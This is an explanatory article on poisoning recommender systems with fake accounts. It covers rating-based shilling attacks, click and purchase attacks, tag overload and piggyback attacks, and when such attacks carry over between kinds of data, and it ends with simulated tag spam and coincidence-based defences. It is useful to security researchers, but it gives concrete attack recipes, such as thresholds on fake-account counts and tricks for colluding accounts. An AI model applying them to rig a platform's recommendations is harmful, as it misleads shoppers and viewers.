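# Poisoning recommender systems through tags, clicks and other non-rating data, and whether the attacks transfer to rating-based systems

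## Ratings, clicks, tags and how fake accounts distort recommendations

A recommender system is software that selects items a person is likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse, such as films on Netflix, videos on YouTube or products on Amazon. Most of these systems record what their users rate, watch, buy or label, and use some people's records to predict other people's tastes. Anyone who can open an account can therefore add to the data the system learns from, and someone with many accounts can add much more. Researchers call adding false data a poisoning attack, though older papers call it "shilling" or "profile injection". The motive is usually commercial, with a seller wanting the system to recommend a product more often or a rival's product less often.

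In early studies of these attacks, the fake accounts submitted star ratings. Many recommender systems learn instead from clicks, views and purchases, and some learn from tags, the words that users attach to items. The findings on fake ratings may or may not apply to these other kinds of data.

### What users leave behind

Explicit feedback is a user's stated judgement of an item, such as a rating of one to five stars. *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan, 2011) treats each rating as a triple of user, item and value. The triples fill a few cells of a large table with a row for every user and a column for every item, and the system predicts the values of the empty cells.

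Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as a click, a view, a play or a purchase. The table now holds only ones and zeros. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), a paper on attacks against such systems, uses a one for positive feedback and a zero for an unknown interaction. A zero does not mean dislike, since the user may never have come across the item. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues made a similar point about systems that learn from web server logs in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (2005). If visitors give page A less attention than page B, one can infer that they prefer B, but not that they dislike A. The ones are also unreliable, because people buy presents for others and click on things by mistake.

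Tags don't fit neatly into either explicit feedback, such as ratings, or implicit feedback, such as clicks. A tag is a word that a user attaches to an item, often to find it again later, and a tag assignment is the record of one user attaching one word to one item. A site's users, tags, items and tag assignments together make up its folksonomy. Tagging is deliberate, like rating and unlike much clicking, but a listener who tags a song "Swedish" or "for running" hasn't said how much she likes it (a tag such as "awful" is an exception). A system can treat the act of tagging as a sign of interest, which makes it implicit feedback, or treat the word as a description of the item, more like a catalogue entry. An attacker can abuse the descriptive use by adding many popular tags to an item (an overload attack) or by giving it the same tags as a popular item (a piggyback attack).

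### Three ways to fill in the table

Collaborative filtering methods recommend items to a user based on other people's preferences, without needing any information about the items themselves. Three versions recur in the literature on attacks. In the formulas below, $r_{u,i}$ is user $u$'s rating of item $i$, $\bar r_u$ is the average of $u$'s ratings, and $\hat r_{u,i}$ is the system's prediction of $r_{u,i}$.

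User-based filtering starts by measuring how well two users agree, usually with the Pearson correlation over the items that both have rated:

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)^2}}$$

It then takes a set $N$ of the users most similar to $u$ who have rated the item, often twenty of them, and predicts

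$$\hat r_{u,i}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_{v\in N}\text{sim}(u,v)\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v\in N}|\text{sim}(u,v)|}$$

The idea is that people who agreed with you before will agree with you again. Subtracting each user's average rating ("mean-centring") adjusts for some people giving more stars than others.

Item-based filtering compares columns of the table where the user-based method compares rows. The usual measure is the adjusted cosine:

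$$\text{sim}(i,j)=\frac{\sum_u (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_u (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_u (r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)^2}}$$

The prediction is the average of the user's own ratings of the most similar items $J$, weighted by similarity:

$$\hat r_{u,i}=\frac{\sum_{j\in J}\text{sim}(i,j)\,r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j\in J}|\text{sim}(i,j)|}$$

You will probably like an item if other people treat it the same way as items you liked. On a table of ones and zeros there is no rating scale to correct for, and the plain cosine between two items is the number of users who interacted with both, divided by the square root of the product of the two items' user counts.

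Matrix factorisation drops the search for neighbours. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, describe its premise as the assumption that a small number of hidden factors is enough to represent users' past behaviour. A common form is

$$\hat r_{u,i}=\mu+b_u+b_i+x_u\cdot y_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_u$ is the user's bias (how far above or below average this person tends to rate), and $b_i$ is the item's bias. The vectors $x_u$ and $y_i$ are short lists of numbers that place the user and the item along a few hidden dimensions of taste, and the predicted rating is higher when the two vectors align. The system chooses the biases and vectors so that the formula fits the known ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty on large values.

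### Predicting a rating and ranking a list

A system can use these formulas to predict how many stars a user would give a film, or to list the N items that suit her best. Ekstrand and colleagues call these the predict task and the recommend task. Many systems recommend items by sorting their predictions, but an attacker may still manage to distort one and not the other.

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) examined 137,991 searches for recommendations on MovieLens, the film site that their research group ran, and found that the median search ended within the first 40 items. Hardly anyone will see what an attack does to the 500th film on the list. Equal changes in a predicted rating also don't always have the same effect, since raising a film from 2 stars to 3 leaves it out of sight, while raising it from 4 to 5 may put it at the top.

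Attack studies report two measures. Prediction shift is the average change in the predicted rating of the attacked item, and hit ratio is the share of users or queries whose top-N list contains that item. A system that learns from clicks produces relevance scores that only rank items, so a shift of 0.5 in such a score has no meaning outside that system. Hit ratio works for both rating-based and click-based systems, but hit ratios are hard to compare when list lengths or catalogue sizes differ.

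### The classic attack with ratings

Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues give a small example in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*. Alice has rated four books 5, 2, 3 and 3. User6's ratings correlate best with hers, at 0.94, and User6 gave a further book only 2 stars, so the system predicts that Alice would dislike it. Eve, who wants to sell that book, creates three accounts that each give it 5 stars and rate a few others plausibly. One of these accounts correlates with Alice at 1.00, so it replaces User6 as her nearest neighbour and the prediction rises from 2 to 5. The example uses the neighbour's rating as the prediction. With the mean-centred formula, still using only the nearest neighbour, the prediction rises from 2.25 to 4.5, and Alice gets the same bad recommendation.

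Eve's book is the target item. The recorded activity of each of her accounts is a fake profile, and the other books in it are filler items, included to make the profile resemble a real user's. She is promoting the target, which the older papers call a "push" attack. To demote a rival's book (a "nuke" attack), she would give it 1 star. Attack size is the number of fake profiles, usually given as a percentage of genuine users, so ten fake profiles among a thousand genuine users make a 1% attack.

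The standard attacks differ mainly in how they choose the filler ratings, and so in what the attacker has to know. O'Mahony and colleagues had shown that injected users could raise or lower predictions. Lam and Riedl built on those experiments and gave two attack designs the form that later work adopted.

- In the **random attack**, each fake account draws its filler ratings from a normal distribution around the average of all ratings in the system. On their MovieLens data that meant a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1, which an outsider could estimate from a sample.
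- In the **average attack**, the account draws each filler rating from a distribution around that particular item's own average. The attacker needs an average for every filler item, which many sites publish.
- The **bandwagon attack** came from a group at DePaul University. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, describe profiles that give top marks to the target and to a few best-sellers, with random ratings for the other filler items. Since a great many real users have rated the best-sellers, the fake accounts look similar to a great many people, and the attacker needs to know nothing except what is popular.

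Mobasher and colleagues distinguish this knowledge cost from the execution cost, the effort of creating the accounts and entering the ratings. They argue that execution cost still matters when software enters the ratings, because a site can limit how fast anyone builds up a profile.

Lam and Riedl tested these ideas on 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They chose 22 target films, from unreleased ones to long-standing favourites, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts. Their system, like practical systems, reduced the similarity between two users who had rated few of the same films, so an account like Eve's, with a handful of ratings, would have had little influence. They got round this by having every fake account rate every film. The results below are for 100 accounts promoting the targets.

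| Algorithm | Attack | Change in predicted rating (stars) | Change in number of target films per user's top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | +0.83 | +1,649% |
| User-based | Average | +1.30 | +1,918% |
| Item-based | Random | +0.07 | +229% |
| Item-based | Average | +0.47 | +117% |

In the user-based system, the average attack raised the number of target films in an average user's top 40 from 0.57 to about eleven. In the item-based system, that number started at 0.24 and stayed below one in every promoting attack, so the system's large percentages describe a small effect. The random attack hardly changed the item-based system's predicted ratings, yet it put more target films into the top 40 than the average attack did, so the change in predictions did not match the change in rankings.

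Demotion was less predictable. The average attack with 100 accounts removed about three quarters of the target films' appearances on the user-based system and 71% on the item-based one. The random attack made the films appear more often on the item-based system, and Lam and Riedl were unsure why. An operator who watched only the system's overall accuracy would have noticed almost nothing, since the average error never rose by more than 0.023 stars.

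The percentage of fake accounts is a poor measure of an attack's size unless the number of ratings per fake account is also known. The 100 fake accounts here amounted to 1.3% of the 7,463 users, but each rated all 3,404 films, while the average genuine user had rated about 134. The attack added about 340,000 ratings to a genuine million. About a quarter of the ratings the system then learned from were fake.

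The effect of an attack also depends on how many ratings the target already has, as the item bias in matrix factorisation shows. In the version that Ekstrand and colleagues give, the system computes $b_i$ by summing the differences between each rating of the item and the rating expected from that user, then dividing by the number of ratings plus a damping constant, for which 25 is a useful value. Suppose that the average rating is 3.6 and that 30 otherwise ordinary-looking fake accounts give the target 5 stars, each 1.4 above expectation. If the item had 10 genuine ratings that matched expectations on average, its bias rises by $42/65$, or about 0.65 stars, for every user. If it had 2,600 such ratings, its bias rises by less than 0.02.

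For a while, item-based filtering looked like a partial defence, because an attacker controls every rating a fake user gives but only some of the ratings an item receives. According to Williams and colleagues, the random, average and bandwagon attacks have little effect on it. The DePaul group then designed the segment attack, which does work against it. Each fake account gives top marks to the target and to a few items that a particular audience already loves, and the lowest mark to everything else it rates, so that the target's ratings come to resemble those of the favourites. Williams and colleagues tested it on a smaller MovieLens set of 943 users, with *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds* as the favourites. Adding about ten fake accounts, a 1% attack, raised the item-based prediction for the target by about 0.6 stars among horror fans. The average effect over all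 users was unremarkable, but horror fans are the audience that a seller promoting a horror film wants to reach.

### From stars to behaviour

All of these experiments used star ratings, though the commercial systems that worried the researchers often did not. When Lam and Riedl introduced the problem in 2004, they mentioned Amazon's automatic recommendations, which drew on what a customer had recently looked at or bought, but they ran their tests on films rated from one to five stars. Within a year, Burke and colleagues wrote that the existing attack studies used explicit ratings, and that anyone securing a system that learns from behaviour must account for how its data differ.

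Later descriptions of the field put more emphasis on user behaviour. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, give clicks, likes and collections as their examples of the interactions that a recommender trains on. They also describe a shift from fixed recipes, such as the random attack, to fake profiles that an algorithm optimises against a model of the system. Nguyen and colleagues list clicks, views and purchases among the data that recommenders rely on, but they still describe a typical poisoning attack as fake users with fake ratings.

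Researchers tend to assert in passing how far deployed systems depend on behavioural data. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* deals only with implicit feedback, citing its prevalence in real applications but giving no figure. The claim is plausible, since every shop has purchase records and only some of its customers leave reviews.

In *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems*, the most recent survey in this group, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the injection of malicious data as a long-term threat to recommender systems and criticise existing defences for rarely dealing with real, unlabelled data. They sort attacks by their targets, by whether they threaten security or privacy, by the attacker's prior knowledge, and by whether they aim at other kinds of recommender. They do not sort attacks by the type of data that the fake accounts produce, so readers must check the individual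 experiments to learn whether a result about ratings also holds for clicks or tags.

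## What an attacker can change with ratings, clicks and tags

A fake account can do only what the site allows a genuine account to do, and the recommender learns only from the actions the site records. On a site with star ratings, Eve can give her own book 5 stars and a rival's book 1 star. On a site that learns from purchases, she can buy her own book but has no equivalent of a 1-star rating for the rival's. On a tagging site, she can attach words to both. The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind of data, though individual sites differ.

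| | Ratings | Clicks, views, plays and purchases | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the site stores | A value for each user and item, such as 4 stars | A 1 for each user and item, or a count of repeated actions | A triple of user, tag and item |
| Whether a user can express dislike | Yes, with a low value | No | Only through the meaning of the word |
| Cost and checks for each action | Usually an account; some sites also require a purchase | Very little for a click or view, sometimes not even an account; for a purchase, the price and a means of payment | Usually an account |
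| Volume per account | One rating per item | Any number of repeats, unless the site caps them | Each word once per item, but many different words |
| Traces for a detector | Odd values, close agreement between accounts, bursts of ratings | Timing, repetition, odd combinations of items | Odd vocabulary, words that don't suit the item, bursts of tagging |
| Path from record to recommendation | Similar users or items, or fitted biases and vectors, give a predicted rating | Shared users or fitted vectors give a ranked list | Tag counts give search results; similar tag profiles give a ranked list |

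### Values, counts and empty cells

An attacker who submits ratings chooses both an item and a score. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020), each fake user gives the target item a high score and gives chosen integer scores to a limited number of filler items. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes the same choices, with limits on the number of accounts and filler items and the range of scores, because accounts cost money and conspicuous ones get caught.

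In binary click data, an attacker chooses only which items a fake profile clicks, while in rating data the attacker also chooses the scores. With 50 filler items and five possible scores, there are $5^{50}$ ways to score the same set of items. Most of these are useless, but the standard attacks depend on some of them. The average attack differs from the random attack only in the scores it gives to filler items, so the two are identical in click data. The segment attack can't give low scores in click data, because the attacker can only leave an item unclicked.

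Clicks and plays do offer a number of a different kind, since an account can repeat them. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, describe a recommender for television shows that they built from viewing records. They argue that a star rating measures how much someone likes an item, while a count measures how confident the system can be that she likes it at all. A viewer may watch her favourite film once and a series she merely quite likes every week. Their model therefore splits each record in two. The preference $p_{u,i}$ is 1 if user $u$ has watched show $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the confidence $c_{u,i}$ grows with the number of viewings $n_{u,i}$. The system then chooses the user vectors $x_u$ and item vectors $y_i$ that minimise

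$$\sum_{u,i} c_{u,i}\,(p_{u,i}-x_u\cdot y_i)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_u\|x_u\|^2+\sum_i\|y_i\|^2\Big),\qquad c_{u,i}=1+\alpha\,n_{u,i}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large vectors. They found that $\alpha=40$ worked well. At that setting one viewing raises the weight of a cell from 1 to 41, and ten viewings raise it to 401. One fake account that plays the target ten times therefore carries about as much weight in the target's column as ten accounts that play it once each (a total of 410), and the attacker has to register only once.

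How much an attacker gains by repeating an action depends on how the system treats counts. Hu and colleagues also give a version in which confidence grows with the logarithm of the count, so later repeats add less. A system that stores only ones and zeros ignores repeats. By contrast, *A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* (2010) describes a conversion that gives an item a high rating if a user views it for a long time or repeatedly. A script that reloads a page could then produce the equivalent of a 5-star rating.

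The effect of fake accounts also depends on how a model treats missing data. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, note that 99% of the possible ratings in the Netflix data are missing, and their rating models fit only the known ones. If a new film has 30 ratings and all are fake, the system has no other evidence about it. The model of Hu and colleagues fits every user-item pair, including those with no recorded interaction, so each genuine user who has never interacted with the target item pulls its score slightly towards zero. Their formula also has no separate item bias that could raise the target's score for everyone. Fake accounts that click only on the target are therefore unlikely to achieve much against this model, and they do better if they also click on items used by the people the attacker wants to reach. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) describes an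 alternative that samples some of the pairs with no interaction and treats only those as negative.

### Expressing dislike

An attacker who uses clicks to demote a rival's product has no equivalent of a 1-star rating. The attacker can only weaken the product's links to other items, which is possible with some similarity formulas, as the toy example below shows.

A recommender that only counts tags can't tell a hostile tag from a friendly one. Ramezani (2011), in *Using Data Mining for Facilitating User Contributions in the Social Semantic Web*, reports that the most popular tag on Amazon's page for Windows Vista was "defectivebydesign", which users had attached 258 times. One of the accounts that used the tag most had tagged 23,496 items. Ramezani treats this as an attack meant to demote the product, but it could also have been a sincere protest, since the same account often used the tag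 "drm", short for software that restricts copying. Shoppers who read the page would see the criticism, but a recommender that only counts tags would link Vista to other products with the same tag, and may even recommend it to people who use that tag often.

### What each action costs and what it leaves behind

Studies usually limit how many accounts an attacker controls and how many records each account can contain. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) allows the attacker to add 1% as many fake users as genuine ones, gives each fake user no more interactions than the average genuine user, and describes this as a common setting. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* also caps the ratio of fake to genuine users and the number of items per fake user.

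These budgets don't include the cost of each action. A profile with thirty filler items costs almost nothing if the items are web pages to open, but a lot if they are products to buy. Both profiles look the same in a table of ones and zeros, so a simulation that treats purchases as clicks can underestimate the cost of attacking a shop.

There is some evidence that fake accounts are scarce. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) cites a finding that half of the compromised machines under an attacker's control in online social networks each maintain fewer than ten fake users. The finding is about social networks, though, and an attacker with many machines could still run many accounts.

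An account can also attach more useful tags than ratings to a single item. A second rating of the same book normally replaces the first, and repeating a tag on the same item adds nothing, but according to Ramezani there is typically no limit on how many different tags an item can receive. In Ramezani's data from Delicious, a bookmarking site, the average user had tagged 94 items with nearly four words each, about 360 tag assignments in all. These figures overstate what a typical account does because the sample excluded the rarest users, items and tags. Still, a fake account could attach a few hundred tags there without its volume alone exposing it.

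Wang and colleagues list invisibility, knowledge and cost as constraints on the attacker. A detector for ratings can look for scores that are too uniform or too far from an item's average. Records of ones and zeros contain no scores, so a detector has only timing and the choice of items to examine. With tags, it can examine the words. Pitsilis, Ramampiaro and Langseth (2019) did this in *Securing Tag-based recommender systems against profile injection attacks*, where they trained classifiers to pick out fake postings. They also warn that an attacker who knows which tags look suspicious can use others. Ramezani describes disguise as a trade-off, since a profile that resembles a real person's is harder to detect but takes more work and takes longer to have an effect.

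### Overload and piggyback attacks

Ramezani classifies attacks on tagging sites by where a visitor starts and what the site then shows. A visitor may click a tag and see a list of items, or view an item and see a list of similar items. An attacker can target either list.

In an **overload attack**, fake accounts tag the target item so that it ranks high when someone searches for one of those tags. An attacker who wants to reach everybody picks the most popular tags on the site, while one who sells coffee picks "coffee" and "mocha". When the search is a single tag, Ramezani's formula ranks items by how many users have given them that tag, so the target needs more of these users than the items above it. Ramezani gives the example of an invented coffee shop called Jonbucks, which needs only a few fake accounts if few bookmarks carry the tag "coffee", but a very large number if Starbucks already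 has the tag 100,000 times.

A **piggyback attack** gives the target the same tags as a popular item, so that the target appears wherever the site suggests something similar to that item. Ramezani describes two methods. In tag duplication, the fake accounts copy the popular item's existing tags onto the target, ideally in the same proportions. In tag overlap, each fake account attaches the same words, which can be random, to both the popular item and the target. A system that compares tags may respond similarly to both methods, but they differ greatly in data that records only which accounts tagged which items. In that data, duplication links the fake accounts only to the target, while overlap links them to both items.

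### Four meanings of transfer

The question of whether an attack "transfers" can mean four things, and a positive answer to one is little evidence for the others.

**Algorithm transfer**, which recent papers usually call "transferability", means that the same fake profiles work on a different algorithm that uses the same kind of data. Sites rarely disclose their algorithms, so attackers design profiles against a surrogate model and hope that they also work on the real system. In one test in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, profiles that raised the target items' hit ratio by 32% on the surrogate model raised it by 16% to 22% on three other models. The data came from MovieLens, which collects star ratings, but the paper uses only ones and zeros, so this was not a test on a rating-based recommender.

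**Conversion transfer** means that an attacker designs profiles for one kind of data, converts the records, and uses them against a system that learns from another kind. Each click might become a 4-star rating, or each rating might become a 1. Researchers call converting ratings into ones and zeros binarisation. Conversion transfer is the most direct sense in which an attack on tags or clicks could move to a rating-based system.

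**Strategy transfer** means that the attacker keeps the idea and builds new profiles with whatever actions the other site offers. Wang and colleagues describe the bandwagon attack as a way to strengthen the connection between the target and popular items. On a rating site, the fake accounts give top marks to both, and on a shopping site they view or buy both. On a tagging site, a piggyback attack serves the same purpose. Because the attacker reuses no fake records, success on each site shows that the idea is general but doesn't show what a converted profile would do.

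**Cross-signal transfer** occurs when fake tags or clicks change predicted ratings because one model learns from both ratings and other data. Koren and Bell's SVD++ model represents each user partly by which items they have rated, regardless of the scores. Koren and Bell suggest that film rental history, which they could not obtain, would be the natural source of implicit feedback for Netflix. In a model that used this history, a fake rental could affect predicted star ratings without being converted into a rating.

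### A tag attack without its tags

Pitsilis and colleagues illustrate the two tag attacks with a small folksonomy. Four genuine users have tagged three items, and two fake users have tagged a bogus item in an overload attack. Each number is the count of users who attached that word.

| Item | Users who tagged it | dog | food | power | car | web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource #1 | Alice, Bob, David | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
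| Resource #2 | Bob, David | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Resource #3 | Alice, Clark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bogus item | Fake A, Fake B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Clark has tagged only Resource #3, with "dog" and "car", so his own row of tags is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0). The system recommends the item whose row has the highest cosine with his. Of the genuine items he hasn't tagged, Resource #2 does best:

$$\cos(\text{Clark},\#2)=\frac{1\cdot1+1\cdot1}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt3}=0.816$$

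The two fake accounts both attached "car" to the bogus item, and one of them added "dog" and the other "food". This gives

$$\cos(\text{Clark},\text{bogus})=\frac{1\cdot1+1\cdot2}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt6}=0.866$$

and Clark now gets the bogus item as his top recommendation. (Pitsilis and colleagues print 0.820 and 0.868, slightly more than their tables give.) They also cite Bob as a victim, but he has already tagged Resource #2, the item that the bogus one displaces, so Clark is the cleaner case. Alice is unaffected. Her words are "food", "power" and "web", and Resource #2 still beats the bogus item for her by 0.333 to 0.236.

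The result also depends on how the tags are weighted. Ramezani gives a common alternative to raw counts, which multiplies each count by $\log(N/n_t)$, where $N$ is the number of items and $n_t$ is the number that carry the tag. Every item in this example carries "dog" and "car", so both tags would get a weight of zero and the attack on Clark would fail. On a real site no tag is on every item, so the weighting would only reduce the effect of popular tags.

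Suppose the same data goes to a shop-style recommender, which records only who has used which item. *Recommender Systems* (2012) describes Amazon's patented algorithm as one of this kind, with cosines between purchase records of ones and zeros. The fake accounts have used only the bogus item, and no genuine user has used it. Its cosine with every other item is therefore zero, so item-based filtering never recommends it. User-based filtering doesn't recommend it to genuine users either, because the fake accounts have no item in common with them. The two extra users would affect only a list of the most popular items.

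The piggyback example from Pitsilis and colleagues fails for the same reason. Its two fake accounts tag their bogus item "dog", "food" and "car", which gives it a tag cosine of 0.825 with Resource #1. This is slightly higher than Resource #2's 0.816, so the attack works on tags. But these accounts also tag only the bogus item, so the attack is a case of tag duplication and has no effect once the tags are removed.

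Tag overlap does better. Let three fake accounts each tag both Resource #1 and the target, with any words at all, and keep only the user-item pairs. Resource #1 now has six users and the target has three, all of them shared:

$$\cos(\text{target},\#1)=\frac{3}{\sqrt{3\cdot6}}=0.707\qquad\cos(\#2,\#1)=\frac{2}{\sqrt{2\cdot6}}=0.577$$

Alice has used Resources #1 and #3. Neither Resource #2 nor the target shares a user with Resource #3, so the system ranks them by their similarity to Resource #1 and recommends the target to her. It has to rank by the sum of similarities here. The weighted average used for star ratings would be 1 for every item, because every entry it averages is a 1. The overload attack reached Clark, but this one doesn't, because he has used only Resource #3 and none of the three fake accounts used it.

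Two fake accounts would have produced a tie, and this generalises. Suppose that $k$ fake accounts use both a popular item and a target that nobody else has used. A competing item has $m$ users, of whom $c$ have also used the popular item. The popular item's own number of users appears in both cosines and cancels, so the target wins when

$$k>\frac{c^2}{m}$$

For a competitor with 400 users, 100 of whom have used the popular item, the attacker needs 26 fake accounts. This threshold depends on the competitor, not on the popular item's total number of users, which helps an attacker who wants to link his product to a best-seller. Real systems often discount similarities based on few shared users, which would raise the number.

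Under the same formula, a click attacker can also demote an item. Before the attack, the cosine between Resources #2 and #1 was $2/\sqrt6=0.816$ (the same figure as Clark's tag score, by coincidence). It fell to 0.577 because three more accounts used Resource #1 and ignored Resource #2. An attacker could also target Resource #2 directly with six fake accounts that use it and nothing else. This would raise its number of users from two to eight and halve the original cosine to 0.408. Resource #2 would lose its place among the recommendations because it had become more popular, so the attack would partly backfire on a site that also lists its most-viewed items.

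### The same profiles as star ratings

The last step converts the three overlap profiles into star ratings. The tags contain no scores, so the simplest conversion gives every pair the same rating, such as 5 stars, and adds the fake accounts to a system whose genuine ratings vary.

The attack fails in user-based filtering with Pearson correlation. A fake account that gives 5 stars to everything has an average of 5, so each of its ratings differs from its average by zero. The correlation formula then divides zero by zero, and the result is undefined. GroupLens' *similarity functions for user user collaborative filtering* describes the same problem for two users who share a single rating, but here it happens however many ratings they share. Even if the software replaced the undefined value with 1, the fake account's contribution to the prediction would be $1\times(5-5)=0$. The adjusted cosine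 of item-based filtering also subtracts each user's average, so the three fake accounts create no similarity between the target and Resource #1.

Matrix factorisation responds differently because of the item bias. In the simpler of two estimation methods that Koren and Bell describe, the bias is again a damped average with a constant of 25, here of the differences between the item's ratings and the average of all ratings. With the Netflix average of 3.6 and three fake 5-star ratings, the target's bias rises from 0 to $4.2/28=0.15$ stars for every user. If the conversion had used 3 stars, the bias would have fallen to $-0.06$ and the attack would have hurt the product it was meant to promote. If the genuine records had also been converted to one identical rating, that rating would be the average and every item's bias would be 0.

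Koren and Bell's more accurate method fits user and item biases together, so a fake user's own bias absorbs part of the 5 stars. If the penalty on large values is weak and we ignore the taste vectors, the system tries to satisfy $b_u+b_{\#1}=1.4$ and $b_u+b_{\text{target}}=1.4$ for each fake account, so the target ends up with the same bias as Resource #1. The attack therefore works better with a popular item that people also rate highly. Koren and Bell report that item biases on Netflix averaged $-0.26$, so a film picked at random would more often lower the target's bias than raise it.

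An attacker who can choose the ratings would vary them. Giving the target 5 stars and a few well-known items other scores would make the correlation defined again, but this is an ordinary rating attack, and so a case of strategy transfer. Even then, a profile taken from a short tagging history would carry little weight in user-based systems that discount small overlaps. According to GroupLens, these systems usually multiply the similarity of two users by the number of items they share, capped at 50, and divide the result by 50. An account that shares two items with Alice therefore keeps 4% of its similarity to her.

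### Conditions for an attack to carry over

The conditions below are deductions from the formulas above and a folksonomy with four genuine users, and no experiment stands behind them.

- When a system keeps only the record of who used what, a tag attack can affect neighbour-based filtering only if the fake accounts have also used items that the intended audience uses. Overload attacks and tag duplication fail this condition unless the attacker adds such items as filler, and tag overlap meets it.
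- When tags or clicks become ratings with one constant score, the receiving system must either treat shared users as evidence of similarity or have an item bias. Plain cosine does the first and matrix factorisation with biases does the second. Pearson correlation and the adjusted cosine do neither.
- Where the item bias is the route, the constant must be above the average rating. If the system fits user and item biases together, it also matters how well people rate the other items in the fake profile.
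- When ratings become ones and zeros, promotion can survive, but an attack that uses low marks may reverse. If every rating counts as a 1, a 1-star rating meant to demote a rival becomes a sign of interest in it, and the segment attack links its target to all the items it marked down. The alternative is a threshold. If only ratings of 4 or 5 stars count as a 1, the segment attack keeps its links to the favourites and loses the low marks, and the demotion attack leaves no record of the rival at all.
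- For cross-signal transfer, the poisoned signal has to enter the part of the model that predicts ratings. Koren and Bell train SVD++ by looping over known ratings, so in a version that also used clicks, a fake account that clicked and never rated anything would have no effect. A single rating would be enough to bring its clicks into the training.

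## Simulated attacks on tag data

Researchers have simulated attacks on tagging sites since at least 2007, mostly to find out whether fake tags can distort search results. *Combating Spam in Tagging Systems* (Koutrika, Effendi and colleagues, 2007) examines how many malicious users a site can tolerate. People disagree about which tags on a real site are wrong, such as "ugly" on a photo of a person, so the researchers built an artificial site where every tag was correct or incorrect by definition.

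### An artificial tagging site

The simulated site had 10,000 documents, 500 tags and 1,000 users, each of whom made ten tag assignments. Every document had 25 correct tags, drawn at random. For each assignment, a user picked a random document. Honest users gave it one of its correct tags, and bad users gave it one of the 475 incorrect ones. By default, 10% of the users were bad.

A visitor then searched for one tag and got ten documents. Boolean search picks them at random from all documents with that tag. Occurrence-based search ranks documents by how often users have attached the tag, which is the rule that overload attacks exploit. Koutrika and colleagues scored each list with a measure they called SpamFactor:

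$$\text{SpamFactor}(t)=\frac{1}{H_K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{w(d_i)}{i},\qquad H_K=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{i}$$

$d_i$ is the document in position $i$ for tag $t$, and $w(d_i)$ is 1 if the tag is wrong for that document and 0 otherwise. $K$ is the length of the list, and for a list of ten, $H_K$ is about 2.93. A ten-document list with one wrong document scores 0.34 if that document is first and 0.03 if it is tenth. They considered a score below 0.1 tolerable, which a list with one wrong document achieves if that document is fourth or lower.

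SpamFactor rose linearly with the number of bad users. Koutrika and colleagues concluded that fewer than 2% bad users do little harm and more than 12% do too much. Most of this result follows from how the simulation was set up. Each tag has about twenty assignments, and the share of wrong ones equals the share of bad users. Boolean search picks from these assignments at random, so its expected SpamFactor also equals the share of bad users, which is 0.02 at the lower threshold and 0.12 at the upper. The thresholds would be different on a site where people tag more, or where the bad users all promote one item.

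Occurrence-based search improved when everyone tagged more. Honest users chose from only 25 correct tags per document, so they increasingly repeated each other, while the bad users' tags were scattered over 475 wrong ones. Boolean search got worse because it doesn't count repeated tags.

### Trusting users who agree with others

The defence that Koutrika and colleagues proposed gives more weight to users whose tags match other people's. A user's coincidence factor is

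$$c(u)=\sum_{(d,t)\in P_u}\ \sum_{v\neq u} n_v(d,t)$$

where $P_u$ is the set of document-tag pairs that user $u$ has created and $n_v(d,t)$ is the number of times user $v$ has attached tag $t$ to document $d$. A document's rank for a tag is the sum of the factors of everyone who gave it that tag, divided by the total for all users.

In one example, users 1 and 2 wrongly attach tag *a* to document 1, and user 3 correctly attaches it to document 2. Counting the tags puts document 1 first, by two to one. But users 1 and 2 agree only with each other, so each has a factor of 1. User 3 agrees with other people on two further tags and has a factor of 3. Adding up the factors instead puts document 2 first, by three to two. On the artificial site, this method cut SpamFactor to about half its level under occurrence-based search.

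It works much less well when malicious users collude. If a third malicious user repeated the false tag in the example, each of the three would agree with two others, and document 1 would win six to three. In general, $k$ colluders who repeat one false tag have a combined weight of $k(k-1)$, so doubling their number roughly quadruples their weight.

On the artificial site the effect was even stronger, because honest users' tags rarely coincided. The site had 250,000 correct document-tag pairs and only 9,000 honest assignments, so an honest user had about 0.36 coincidences on average, and most had none. If 100 bad users each used one of their ten assignments on an agreed false tag, each would have a coincidence factor of 99, and their other nine false tags would also move up in the search results. When Koutrika and colleagues raised the probability that a bad user joined the shared attack,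 coincidence-based search got worse quickly at first, then recovered as the attackers put nearly everything into one document and had few other false tags left. They found little that could protect searches for the attacked tag itself.

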